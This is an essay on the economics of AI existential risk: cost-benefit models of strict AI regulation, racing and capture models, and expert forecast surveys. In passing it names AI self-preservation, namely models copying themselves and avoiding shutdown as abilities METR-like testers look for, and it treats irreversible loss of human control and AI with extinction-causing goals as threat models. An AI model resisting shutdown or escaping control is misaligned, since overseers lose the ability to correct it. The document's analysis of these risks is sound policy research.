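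The larger spending figures are inconsistent with the dollar value of risk reduction they start from. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 a person, but in the model it lowers the risk only from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000 a person. The March 2025 version seems to measure the value of life in years of consumption but the spending in ten-year blocks, which would overstate the value of safety about tenfold. The simple calculation is a safer guide. It implies that spending as ineffective as in Jones's central case isn't worthwhile, since a full year's GDP would lower the risk by only a quarter of a percentage point. The result depends almost entirely on how much a given sum reduces the risk.

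### How much risk growth is worth

The largest cost of a strict law may be the growth and the cures that it delays. In an earlier paper, Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which appeared in a journal as *The AI Dilemma* (2024), asked how much extinction risk those benefits are worth. Suppose that AI makes consumption grow at a rate g, and that each year of using it carries a chance δ of killing everyone. Another year is worth the danger as long as the extra growth outweighs the expected loss of life. Society should stop when

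u(y) / (u′(y) · y) = g / δ

Here y is consumption per person, u(y) is the well-being it brings, and u′(y) is the well-being from one more dollar. The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For Americans it is now about 6, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and each person consumes around $40,000 a year.

As people get richer, they value an extra dollar less and being alive more, so the left side rises until it meets the right. How fast it rises depends on the curvature of the utility function, γ. With γ = 1, called log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, without limit. With γ = 2, the well-being that income can bring has an upper limit, and the average American is already at six sevenths of it, so few people would risk their lives for the rest.

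Jones illustrates this with invented rates of 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, so the right side is 10:

| Curvature γ | Years society should use the AI | Rise in consumption | Total extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2%, the right side is 5, which is already below 6, so society should not use the AI at all in any row. A twofold difference in the risk can therefore matter as much as the entire disagreement over curvature.

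In a second version, the risk comes all at once, when society adopts the AI. With γ = 2, people should accept a risk of up to 4.9% for 10% growth, and only 7.1% for infinite consumption. If AI also halves the death rate, the limit rises to 29%, because longer life doesn't lose its value the way extra income does and is measured in the same units as the risk of extinction.

A permanent ban would have to reduce existential risk by these amounts to be worthwhile. A one-year delay would have to reduce it by far less. With the same equations and a low baseline risk, the threshold is about 0.2 percentage points if AI only speeds up growth, and about 0.65 if AI also halves the death rate. The second figure is close to the 0.7 points Barnett calculated for a one-year pause by simply counting deaths.

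Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a much stricter limit on the risk a benevolent planner would accept from transformative AI, defined as AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. In their central case, AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, γ is 1.5, and the planner discounts the future by 3% a year. The planner should then build the AI only if the chance of immediate extinction is below 0.28%. With log utility, the limit is 45%.

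The 0.28% figure depends on how far consumption exceeds subsistence as well as on curvature. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the subsistence level. With γ = 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones. If Jones's value replaces theirs and nothing else changes, the tolerable risk rises from 0.28% to about 16%. Jones took his value from what people pay for safety, so it is the better guide to what voters would accept. A stricter limit might still suit someone who, like many people, thinks the end of humanity is worse than the same number of separate deaths.

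Growiec and Prettner also calculate that a planner with log utility would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. Even after that cut, consumption growing at 30% would return to its original level in about seven years.

Most estimates of γ are above 1, which favours caution. But they are based on how people treat gains and losses of money, and Growiec and Prettner warn that nobody knows whether the same value describes how people feel about extinction.

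### Leaving future generations out

In Jones's earlier model, giving more weight to future generations can either lower or raise the tolerable risk from AI. If AI only makes people richer, more weight on the future lowers the tolerable risk, eventually to zero. If AI also halves the death rate, the tolerable risk can exceed 90%, because every later generation lives longer too.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, want governments to leave future generations out of the calculation because voters would soon remove a government that treated it as an overwhelming loss if future people never existed. Such a government would accept almost any sacrifice today for a tiny cut in the risk of extinction. They argue that governments don't need to count future generations anyway, because the ordinary cost-benefit analysis that agencies apply to roads already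 justifies much more spending to prevent catastrophes.

Their example is an American programme against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, and they judge that the programme would make one at least 0.1 percentage points less likely. The rest is arithmetic:

1. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five in every nine people, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points.
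2. Among 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounted at 7% a year for ten years, the benefit is worth $646 billion today.

About $517 billion of that goes to Americans who are already alive, so the programme would be worth its cost even if benefits to everyone else were ignored. The estimate uses low-end values at each step. At Jones's rate, reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be worth $3.3 trillion.

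The 0.1 figure is the weakest part of the argument. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a large set of worlds like ours and claiming that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. This seemingly modest claim is still a guess, and Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about such numbers apply to it. The example also has little bearing on strict regulation, because AI accounts for at most $10 billion of the money, which would pay for safety research and governance work and would not slow any company down. Shulman and Thornley count very cautious regulation of technology as a burden, since people might miss out on cures.

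Their method is still useful for judging a strict law. On their cautious assumptions, a rule that lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth up to $646 billion to the United States, with the benefits it delays counted as part of its cost. If other countries share that cost, a more expensive rule can be worthwhile for each of them, because they all gain from the lower risk.

### A cap on risk with a limit on delay

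Comparing a rule with these limits requires knowing how much danger it removes and what must be given up in exchange. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan models a leading AI company between the arrival of AI that can fully automate software engineering and the arrival of AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all mental work. The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control. The company divides its computing power among serving customers, making its models more capable and making them safer.

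In the model, running a powerful system is dangerous for as long as it goes on, and each step to a stronger system is dangerous however slowly the company takes it. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both kinds of danger for all later systems. So slowing down helps only if the company uses the time for safety research.

The regulator promises to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe, which is one of four pacing options from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan sets the cap at about 1.6% a month for each of three companies. The regulator also promises that no stage of development will arrive more than 12 months late, because a foreign rival might have taken the lead by then.

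Whether the regulator can keep both promises depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody knows. Gan picks a standard value, at which a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3% of all later danger. Without any safety knowledge, the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows, so the company has to halve the danger almost six times. If it puts all its computing power into safety, each halving takes 2.9 months. The total is about 17 months, which fits within the 30 months allowed for development (18 at full speed plus 12 of permitted delay). If research is less than 0.57 times as productive as the standard value, the regulator cannot keep both promises under any rule.

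Gan then gives a plan that works if productivity is at least 0.69 of the standard:

1. For 12 months, the company puts all its computing power into safety research and its systems get no more capable.
2. Its computing power quadruples in that time, so it can then follow its original development path using an eighth of the total, where it would have needed half.
3. The other seven eighths goes to safety research until development ends in month 30.

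At a research productivity of 0.69, the chance of catastrophe is 8% under the plan, compared with 75% at full speed. The company doesn't serve customers until month 30, so they lose all of the value of AI services over the first two years and 13% of it over five years. The 75% is for the standard productivity. Full speed would be even more dangerous with weaker research, so the comparison understates the plan's benefit.

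Customers would lose much less under the rule if the regulator knew more about how productive safety research is. If it could rule out productivity below the standard value, the company could stop for 7.5 months and customers would lose only 4.1% of five-year services, with the same 8% risk. If development takes 36 months at full speed, however, customers would lose 43% of five-year services under the original plan, because they would wait four of the five years.

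Almost none of this rests on measurement:

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the period at full speed | 18 months | AI Futures Project's judgment |
| Risk at full speed, and under a strict regime | 75% and 40% | AI Futures Project's judgment |
| Time a rival needs to catch up | 12 months | AI Futures Project's judgment |
| Productivity of safety research | 8.3% of later danger removed a month | Gan's fit to the 75% and 40% |
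| Growth of computing power | Doubles every six months | A past trend, extended |
| Share of danger from running systems rather than advancing them | Half | Gan's assumption |
| Knowledge that carries over to stronger systems | All of it | Gan's assumption |

The 8% is not independent evidence that regulation works, because it relies on the AI Futures Project's earlier judgment that a strict regime would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. Gan treated that cut as the result of a year's pause. The last row shows that if half of the knowledge goes out of date as systems improve, the plan needs the productivity of safety research to be slightly above the standard value.

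The model is more useful for showing how a rule could backfire even without regulatory capture. If safety research achieves nothing, limiting the computing power for new systems raises the risk by about 5 points, because the company spends longer running dangerous ones. A cap that works mainly by slowing the company down also raises the risk if safety research has only a quarter of its standard productivity, and it delays development by more than four years. Both cases belong under m and b in the formula.

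Gan leaves open whether giving up 13% of services is worthwhile, but Jones's exchange rate gives a rough answer. Suppose AI services during those five years would be worth as much each year as today's GDP. Losing 13% of them would cost 0.65 of a year's GDP, which is equivalent to about 0.55 points of risk. A year's delay in halving the death rate adds a little under half a point, so the two losses together are equivalent to about one point of risk.

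The plan's benefit depends on the baseline risk. Gan found that the limits on productivity stay the same when the full-speed risk is 25%, 10% or 5%, because the danger and the matching cap shrink together. So the plan would cut a 75% risk by 67 points, a 10% risk by a little over 9 points, and a 1% risk by slightly less than one point. At 1%, the reduction isn't worth the sacrifice even if the plan works as intended.

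### Adding capture by hand

The plans in these models work because the models include nobody who would interfere. Growiec and Prettner's planner acts for all of humanity, though they note that a few political leaders or company heads will probably make the decision, and that such people seem unusually willing to gamble. Jones models a single typical person who spends their own money on their own safety. In Gan's model, the company obeys the rule, outside assessors can measure the danger, and the rival appears only as a fixed deadline, although other economists have modelled the race itself. A captured assessor could report a risk below the cap whatever the true risk was, and the plan would fail without anyone noticing.

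The simplest correction is to put w and m back into the formula. This table does that, using invented probabilities and Jones's exchange rate. In it, the law removes one point of risk if it works and adds half a point if it backfires.

| Chance it works | Chance it backfires | Expected fall in risk | Highest justified cost per person | Share of GDP a year for 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1 point | $100,000 | 5.9% |
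| 50% | 0% | 0.5 points | $50,000 | 2.9% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 points | $30,000 | 1.8% |
| 30% | 20% | 0.2 points | $20,000 | 1.2% |
| 30% | 60% | None | Nothing | Nothing |

If a law can fail only by having no effect, the justified cost shrinks in proportion to the law's chance of success but never reaches zero. Someone who thinks regulators fail seven times out of ten should still accept a cost of 1.8% of GDP a year. Only backfiring can reduce the justified cost to zero, so an opponent of even a cheap law has to argue that it would make AI more dangerous, not just that it would probably achieve nothing.

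The same correction applies to Gan's plan, which involves a loss of about one point. If the plan can't backfire, it is worth trying at a baseline risk of 10% if it has more than about an 11% chance of working. At a baseline of 2%, it needs better than even odds. Someone who thinks the danger is small therefore has good reason to oppose such a rule if they believe capture is frequent, but that belief is a poor reason for anyone who puts the danger at 10% or more.

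These calculations include the full losses from regulation whether or not the law works, which overstates the harm from some failures and understates it for others. A rule that companies evade does little good, but it also delays few cures. A licence that protects incumbents raises prices, but the extra money goes to the companies' owners, so economists would count only the services that people no longer buy as a loss. Voters may still object to the transfer. The law's chance of success also depends on how much it costs companies, because a more expensive law gives them more reason to spend money on shaping it in their favour.

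## Models of how companies respond to rules

In the economic models, companies obey whatever rule the regulator sets and change nothing else. Game theorists assume instead that each company seeks its most profitable response, which may mean cutting back on something the rule does not cover. Under this assumption, a law can increase the danger even if officials are honest and every company complies.

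### A minimum standard that lowers safety

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model two kinds of company. A generalist builds a general-purpose model, and a specialist adapts it for one field, such as medicine or law. The product has a level of performance and a level of safety, and it earns more money the higher each of them is. The game runs as follows:

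1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the generalist, the specialist or both.
2. The generalist pays for some performance and some safety, or drops out.
3. The specialist sees the result and adds to it, or drops out.
4. The two companies divide the revenue in a fixed proportion.

In the main example, two companies split the revenue equally. Each unit of safety brings in one unit of revenue, and adding x units costs a company x². Performance works the same way and can be ignored here. Since each company receives only half the revenue from the safety it adds, it stops at 0.25 units, and the finished product has a safety of 0.5.

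Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist to sell only products with a safety of at least 0.4. The current product already meets this standard. If the generalist keeps adding 0.25, it earns half of 0.5, minus a cost of 0.0625, for a total of 0.1875. If it adds nothing, the specialist has to supply the whole 0.4 to sell the product, and the generalist earns half of 0.4, or 0.2, at no cost. So the generalist adds nothing, and safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

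The same formulas give these results for other rules:

| Minimum for the generalist | Minimum for the finished product | Generalist adds | Specialist adds | Final safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| None | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| None | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| None | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

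A minimum of 0.3 has no effect, because the generalist would lose money by exploiting it. A minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety, and adding a token requirement for the generalist doesn't help. Above 0.5, the rule raises safety even if it applies only to the specialist. The last row gives the two companies their highest combined profit from safety, with each earning 0.25 instead of the 0.1875 it earns without a rule. Both companies wanted a safer product even without the rule, but they needed it because neither could trust the other to pay its share.

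Laufer and colleagues prove that if costs are quadratic, as they are here, and both companies would invest in both safety and performance without a rule, then some weak rule on the specialist backfires. This is true even if the companies can renegotiate how they share the revenue. In their model, a rule on the generalist alone never backfires.

Capture could easily produce a harmful rule, because companies that advise a regulator tend to propose their existing practice as the standard, and a standard at or just below existing practice is the kind that backfires. With a minimum of 0.4, for example, the generalist's profit from safety rises slightly while the specialist's falls from 0.1875 to 0.04, so a large developer has a reason to lobby for rules on the uses of AI instead of rules on models.

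It is less clear how far this applies to existential risk. The generalist supplies safety because safety sells, and it can only withdraw what it was supplying. Customers will pay for a medical assistant that gives correct answers, but they may not pay extra to reduce the risk of extinction, most of which falls on other people. If they pay nothing for this, the generalist has no such safety to withdraw, and the rule can't backfire in this way. On the other hand, the specialist in the model can make up for anything the generalist leaves out. In practice, a firm that sells software to hospitals can check an AI's medical answers, but it can't repair an AI that hides its aims. If a frontier developer does cut work on preventing hidden aims, the loss would be worse than the table suggests.

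### Why more competitors raise the danger

Frontier developers also respond to one another. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarises a 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman in which each competitor can cut safety to improve its chance of winning, which encourages the others to do the same. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn model companies that divide limited resources between speed, which raises a company's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI. When the same total resources are spread over more companies, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to end in doom if it arrives.

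A hypothetical contest shows why. Suppose a company's chance of winning equals its share of all spending on speed, and it raises its own spending on speed by 10% at the expense of safety. Against one equal rival, its chance rises from 50% to 52.4%, a relative gain of about 5%. Against nine equal rivals, its chance rises from 10% to 10.9%, a relative gain of about 9%. The company gives up the same amount of safety in both cases, but its relative gain is nearly twice as large with nine rivals.

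Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that reaching AGI is worth the risk to a company only when the number of companies in the market is below a critical size. Above that size, companies still race even though AGI has a negative expected value for them. Suppose that AGI is worth 100 to the winner and that doom is a loss of 200 for every company. At a 20% risk of doom, the winner's expected value is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200 = 40. At 40% it is −20. In this example, the critical size is the number of companies at which the risk reaches one third and the expected value is zero.

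Dropping out doesn't help a company much, because a catastrophe would harm it anyway. If four companies race at a 40% risk of catastrophe, each has a one in four chance of the prize and an expected payoff of 0.25 × 60 − 80 = −65. If one company's exit would lower the risk to 38%, its expected payoff from leaving would be −76, so it stays. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, suggests that this helps explain why some AI executives warn about the technology while investing heavily in it.

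The economists compare several policies, each of which helps only in some conditions:

- **Fewer companies.** Consolidation moves resources from speed to safety.
- **Limits on resources such as computing power.** More resources per company always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the risk of doom reverses at the critical market size. With few companies, extra resources can make AI safer, so a limit may do harm.
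- **Commitment.** If one company can convincingly bind itself to go slowly, its rivals should slow down too, and all of them may be better off.
- **A cautious public project.** A government developer that puts safety first offers a safer route to AGI and encourages private companies to be more careful.

Companies can gain from a limit that binds all of them, so their support for regulation is weak evidence of capture. They may want protection from newcomers, or an end to a race that no company can leave on its own.

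*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a similar race numerically. It starts from the AI Futures Project's judgment that three companies at full speed face a 75% chance of catastrophe, so the differences between the rows below matter more than the values themselves.

| Situation | Computing power spent on making models more capable | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
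| Two companies race | 11% | 53% |
| Three companies race | 50% | 75% |
| Four or five companies race | 95% | 81% |
| One of three almost stops | 35% at each of the other two | 57% |
| A common limit binds all three | 0.06% | 6% |
| A common limit with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 47% |

One company's restraint achieves only about a quarter as much as the same restraint would if it bound all three companies. Gan is therefore less hopeful about voluntary commitment than Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues.

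Companies in this model also offset part of the benefit of a rule that raises safety but doesn't limit speed. If every company has to use 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%, racing companies raise the share they use for capability from 50% to 75%, leaving less for customers. The risk still falls, from 75% to 54%. If audits made safety research more productive, faster racing would cancel between 26% and 34% of the benefit. Estimates that ignore this response therefore overstate r, the reduction in risk when rules work.

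### Why a smaller disaster may not stop a race

Many people expect that a limited AI disaster, often called a warning shot, would frighten companies and governments into slowing down. The finance researcher David Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, argues that it wouldn't. Two players can deploy AGI. Whoever goes first pays a cost I. With probability π the AGI is safe and worth V, of which the other player gets a share S, probably close to zero. Otherwise a catastrophe costs both players D. Their expected payoffs are:

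First: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Second: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected harm from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Going first is better whenever V is greater than I / ((1 − 2S)π), however large D is.

For example, let S = 0, I = 10, π = 0.8, V = 30 and D = 100. The first player expects 24 − 20 − 10 = −6 and the second expects −20. Each player would rather go first, although both would be better off if nobody deployed. If the catastrophe is twice as bad (D = 200), the payoffs fall to −26 and −40, but going first is still better by 14. Tan's "suicide region" is the range of prizes for which a player deploys at an expected loss. It runs from 12.5 to 37.5 when D is 100, and from 12.5 to 62.5 when D is 200.

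A warning shot that convinces both players that D is larger therefore changes nothing. It can even speed up the race if each player believes its own AGI would be safer than its rival's. If a player thinks its rival's AGI has only a 70% chance of being safe, going first earns the player an extra 10 points when D is 100 and an extra 20 when D is 200.

But a disaster would probably also change people's estimates of π, which doesn't cancel. If the players concluded that AGI had less than a one in three chance of being safe, a prize of 30 would no longer cover the cost of deploying it, and each would rather let the other go first. Tan's conclusion applies to an accident that shows how bad a failure would be, but it is weaker for one that shows failure is likely.

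The algebra also assumes that if one player waits, the other will deploy, which leaves out the possibility that neither does. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, the players choose before the race begins, and cooperation becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan replies that the race is already under way.

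Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model a race already in progress and still find that the risk of disaster can lead companies to pause. In their model, two companies can speed up, pause or resume at any time, and each sees the other's progress. A disaster ends the profits of both. If the risk is low, they race. If it is high, racing is no longer stable, and the leader pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate risk, either pattern can last. Pausing becomes harder to sustain if companies can hide their internal systems' capabilities, because a company that races ahead builds a longer lead before its rival reacts. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), where high risk makes each company willing to stop only if the other does, poor monitoring turns the race into a war of attrition. Transparency rules that cover internal capabilities may therefore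 slow a race.

Tan's own remedy is to charge only the player who deploys an unsafe AGI. The charge appears in only one of the two payoffs, so it doesn't cancel out when the two are compared. In the example, a charge of 70 is enough to remove the advantage of going first, because it applies with a probability of 0.2 and so averages 14. The paper's 2026 revision, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, calculates that with a charge of 2D, a player deploys only when the two players together would gain, whatever the prize.

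Nobody could collect such a charge after an extinction, so Tan proposes that the developer deposit the money with an independent custodian before deployment. The developer would lose it for deploying without a safety certificate, even if no disaster followed. For an existential catastrophe, the required deposit of 2D is more than any company or state owns. A smaller deposit would still discourage some deployments, and it suits disasters that people would survive. But if the industry captured the certifier, developers would get their money back without making anything safer.

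Sharing the prize reduces the advantage of going first. In the example, guaranteeing the loser 40% of the value of safe AGI has the same effect as a charge of 2D, and an equal split removes the advantage entirely. One way to share the prize is a windfall clause, under which a developer promises to give away part of any enormous profits.

### Whether entrenched incumbents would make everyone safer

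These models lead to an awkward argument about capture. Suppose the largest AI companies persuade legislators to require a licence that only they can afford:

1. The licence keeps other companies out of the race.
2. With fewer rivals, each remaining company has less to gain by cutting safety.
3. So the risk of catastrophe falls, while customers pay higher prices for a narrower choice of products.

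This would be capture by any ordinary standard, but the law would still count under w in the formula, with a larger c. On Jones's figures, avoiding one percentage point of extinction risk is worth more than a year of national output, so even a large rise in prices could be worth accepting. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) adds another advantage, that a small number of developers are easier to monitor.

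The argument holds only if the excluded companies are serious competitors. In Gan's main results, reducing the number of companies from five to four leaves the risk unchanged, from four to three lowers it by 6 points, and from three to two lowers it by 22. A licence that shuts out start-ups far behind the frontier would raise prices without making anyone safer. To get most of the benefit, the law would have to remove one of the leading companies, which are the ones best able to prevent that.

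The licence also mustn't make winning more valuable, because that could cancel most of the benefit of having fewer companies. Gan calculates how much danger another month's delay must remove before a company will accept the delay. With three companies the figure is 8.3% a month, measured as cumulative hazard, and with two it is 5%. Both figures assume that the losers keep some of the industry's value. If the winner took all of it, Gan's formula would give 8% for two companies, even though arriving first would still only improve a company's odds of winning. A licence that guaranteed each incumbent a secure share of the market would lower the figure instead.

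The companies that the law shuts out may also be the careful ones. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a cautious public developer lowers the risk even though it adds a competitor. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that competing companies sometimes hold back rather than hurry, so they can learn from a rival's experience. This can leave too few companies in the market.

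A more serious reply is that the models count catastrophes in which AI fails, but not those in which it works and a few people use it to take control permanently. A permanent dictatorship run by one company, or by a government that had taken over the company, could deprive humanity of control over its future as surely as a misaligned AI could. Entrenchment makes this more likely, so it belongs under m and b. Entrenchment also makes further capture easier, because two or three companies can agree on what to ask for more readily than twenty can, and each keeps more of the gain. After using the law to shut out newcomers, they could work to weaken its safety requirements, and the regulator would have fewer outside experts to consult.

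Foreign rivals also weaken the argument, because a national licence leaves them in the race. If two American companies compete with one in China, there are still three competitors. Opponents of restraint often treat that race as unavoidable. In 2024 the AI writer Leopold Aschenbrenner called the hope of an international safety treaty "fanciful", in a passage that *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If so, slowing the industry at home could also slow the one abroad. But a law that only removed the smaller domestic companies would give a foreign government little reason to believe that the rest had slowed down.

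Even if all these conditions hold, there are better ways to get the same benefit. In Gan's model, removing one of three companies lowers the risk from 75% to 53%, while a common speed limit lowers it to 47% with at most a year's delay, and to 6% if there is no deadline. Publishing every capability finding immediately would slow the companies to the same pace, because none could get ahead, but in practice releases come late and also help foreign rivals. Prize-sharing needs no barrier to entry. The argument about incumbents is therefore a poor reason to give them the law they want, though it is a reason not to assume that a captured law makes AI more dangerous.

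## Forecasts of transformative AI and of its danger

The race models take the danger as given. Gan's model starts from one forecasting group's figure of 75%, but another group might have given 1%. Such forecasts combine separate judgments about whether transformative AI will arrive, when it will arrive, and how dangerous it will be if it does. In the formula, p covers arrival and timing, and the baseline risk covers the danger. The two are easy to confuse, but a forecaster can give a low chance of doom and still expect a great deal from the technology.

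### Agreement about arrival, disagreement about danger

In the spring of 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues had 11 experts worried about AI and 11 sceptics work together for eight weeks. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. By the end, the median worried expert gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.12%. Yet both groups thought AI would probably outperform people's thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The sceptics put the chance at 90% and the worried group at 88%.

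They disagreed about what would follow. The worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future around 2045, and the sceptics around 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult for an advanced AI, and how well society would respond. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, but hardly anyone changed their forecast.

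Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might bring the groups closer to agreement. One of the best was whether METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, or a similar body would find that a model had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They calculated that learning the answer would narrow the twenty-point gap between the groups by about one percentage point. Experts will probably still disagree about the danger in 2030, so a government that waits for them to agree will have to wait longer than that.

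### What the surveys measure

The most useful recent survey is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which questions AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in repeated waves. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results of Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Respondents estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. They gave one estimate for slow progress up to 2030, with AI as no more than a capable assistant, and another for rapid progress, with AI that matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

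Under slow progress, the median expert put the risk at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. Under rapid progress, the figures were 1%, 5% and 10%. The formula uses conditional forecasts like these, so readers can supply their own odds of rapid progress. Someone who thinks rapid progress is 30% likely, and treats every other future as slow, gets an overall risk by 2100 of 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4%. If rapid progress is 90% likely, the risk is 9.2%. Medians don't strictly combine in this way, but the calculations show roughly how much the overall risk depends on the odds of rapid progress.

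In 2022 the same institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 forecasters worked in teams, argued over their numbers and competed for prizes. They forecast both existential catastrophes and disasters that kill more than a tenth of humanity, which are not necessarily existential. The tournament closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it is now mainly of historical interest. According to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For the death of more than 10% of people, the figures were 12% and 2.13%.

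The experts' estimate of extinction risk was a quarter of their estimate for the smaller disaster, and the superforecasters' was about a sixth. If the same ratios hold for the 2026 panel, its 10% estimate under rapid progress implies roughly a 2% risk of extinction. This conversion is crude and leaves out futures in which people survive but permanently lose control.

A follow-up survey to the tournament asked participants to assume that transformative AI, defined as AI that brings a year in which world output is more than 15% above its previous peak, arrives by 2070. The superforecasters who replied raised their median forecast of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 3%. The wording alone could explain much of the superforecasters' increase, because the follow-up, unlike the original question, didn't say that AI had to cause the extinction, and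 superforecasters had already put extinction from all causes at 1% in the main tournament. Their lower original forecast may also have partly reflected doubt that the technology would come.

People who work on preventing these disasters give far higher numbers. In February 2026, the organisers of a meeting for leaders in AI safety and existential risk asked guests for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to make their answers public, the median was 25%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. People who think the risk is negligible rarely choose this career, so the sample leaves out most of those who would have answered 1%. One critic who saw the results guessed that the guests represented perhaps 30% of the thinking on the subject. The question also covered every cause, not just AI. One respondent put extinction below 10% and thought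 disempowerment was much more likely, but not necessarily bad.

Other surveys use a much lower threshold for disaster. In work described by the University of Queensland (2026), experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if nobody acted over the next five years. Catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. A $100 billion loss would be painful but is hardly comparable to extinction. The 2026 panel's experts gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Depending on the question, the same experts' estimate of the chance of an AI disaster by 2050 could be accurately reported as 62% or 1%.

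| Who answered | Event by 2100 | Assumption | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, any cause | None | 25% |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI kills more than 10% of people | None | 12% |
| AI experts, 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of people | Rapid progress by 2030 | 10% |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | None | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills more than 10% of people | None | 2.13% |
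| AI experts, 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of people | Slow progress by 2030 | 2% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | None | 0.38% |

The experts surveyed in 2022 gave a higher figure without assuming rapid progress than the experts surveyed in 2026 gave when assuming it. This doesn't show that experts have become less worried, because the two surveys reached different people and only about 30 AI experts answered in 2022.

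These numbers may understate the baseline risk, which assumes that governments adopt no strict rules, because respondents may have expected such rules and thought they would help. The 2026 experts gave even odds that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, and some thought that smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before a tenth of humanity died.

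### Whether governments will stay democratic

The panel also forecast how many of the ten largest economies would be authoritarian, which matters for proposals to give governments more power. Two of them, China and Russia, are now authoritarian on the Economist Intelligence Unit's index. With no assumption about AI, the median expert expected about the same number in 2040. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert gave roughly a 25% chance that at least two of the other eight would turn authoritarian. If all eight are equally likely to do so, each has at least a 6% chance (25% × 2/8), and more once cases where only one country turns authoritarian are included.

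A licensing office outlasts the government that creates it, and a leader who wanted to stay in power would benefit from deciding who may train powerful AI. This risk belongs under m and b. But respondents who expected more authoritarian states argued that rapid AI progress would strengthen surveillance, censorship and repression. Their forecast therefore also supports Wei Dai's point that a pause would give people time to prevent tyranny. It is a better argument for giving courts and legislatures some control over the regulator than for having no regulator.

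### How soon it could arrive

METR measures progress by a model's "time horizon", the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If the doubling continued, they would reach 2,000 hours, about a working year, in a little under two years.

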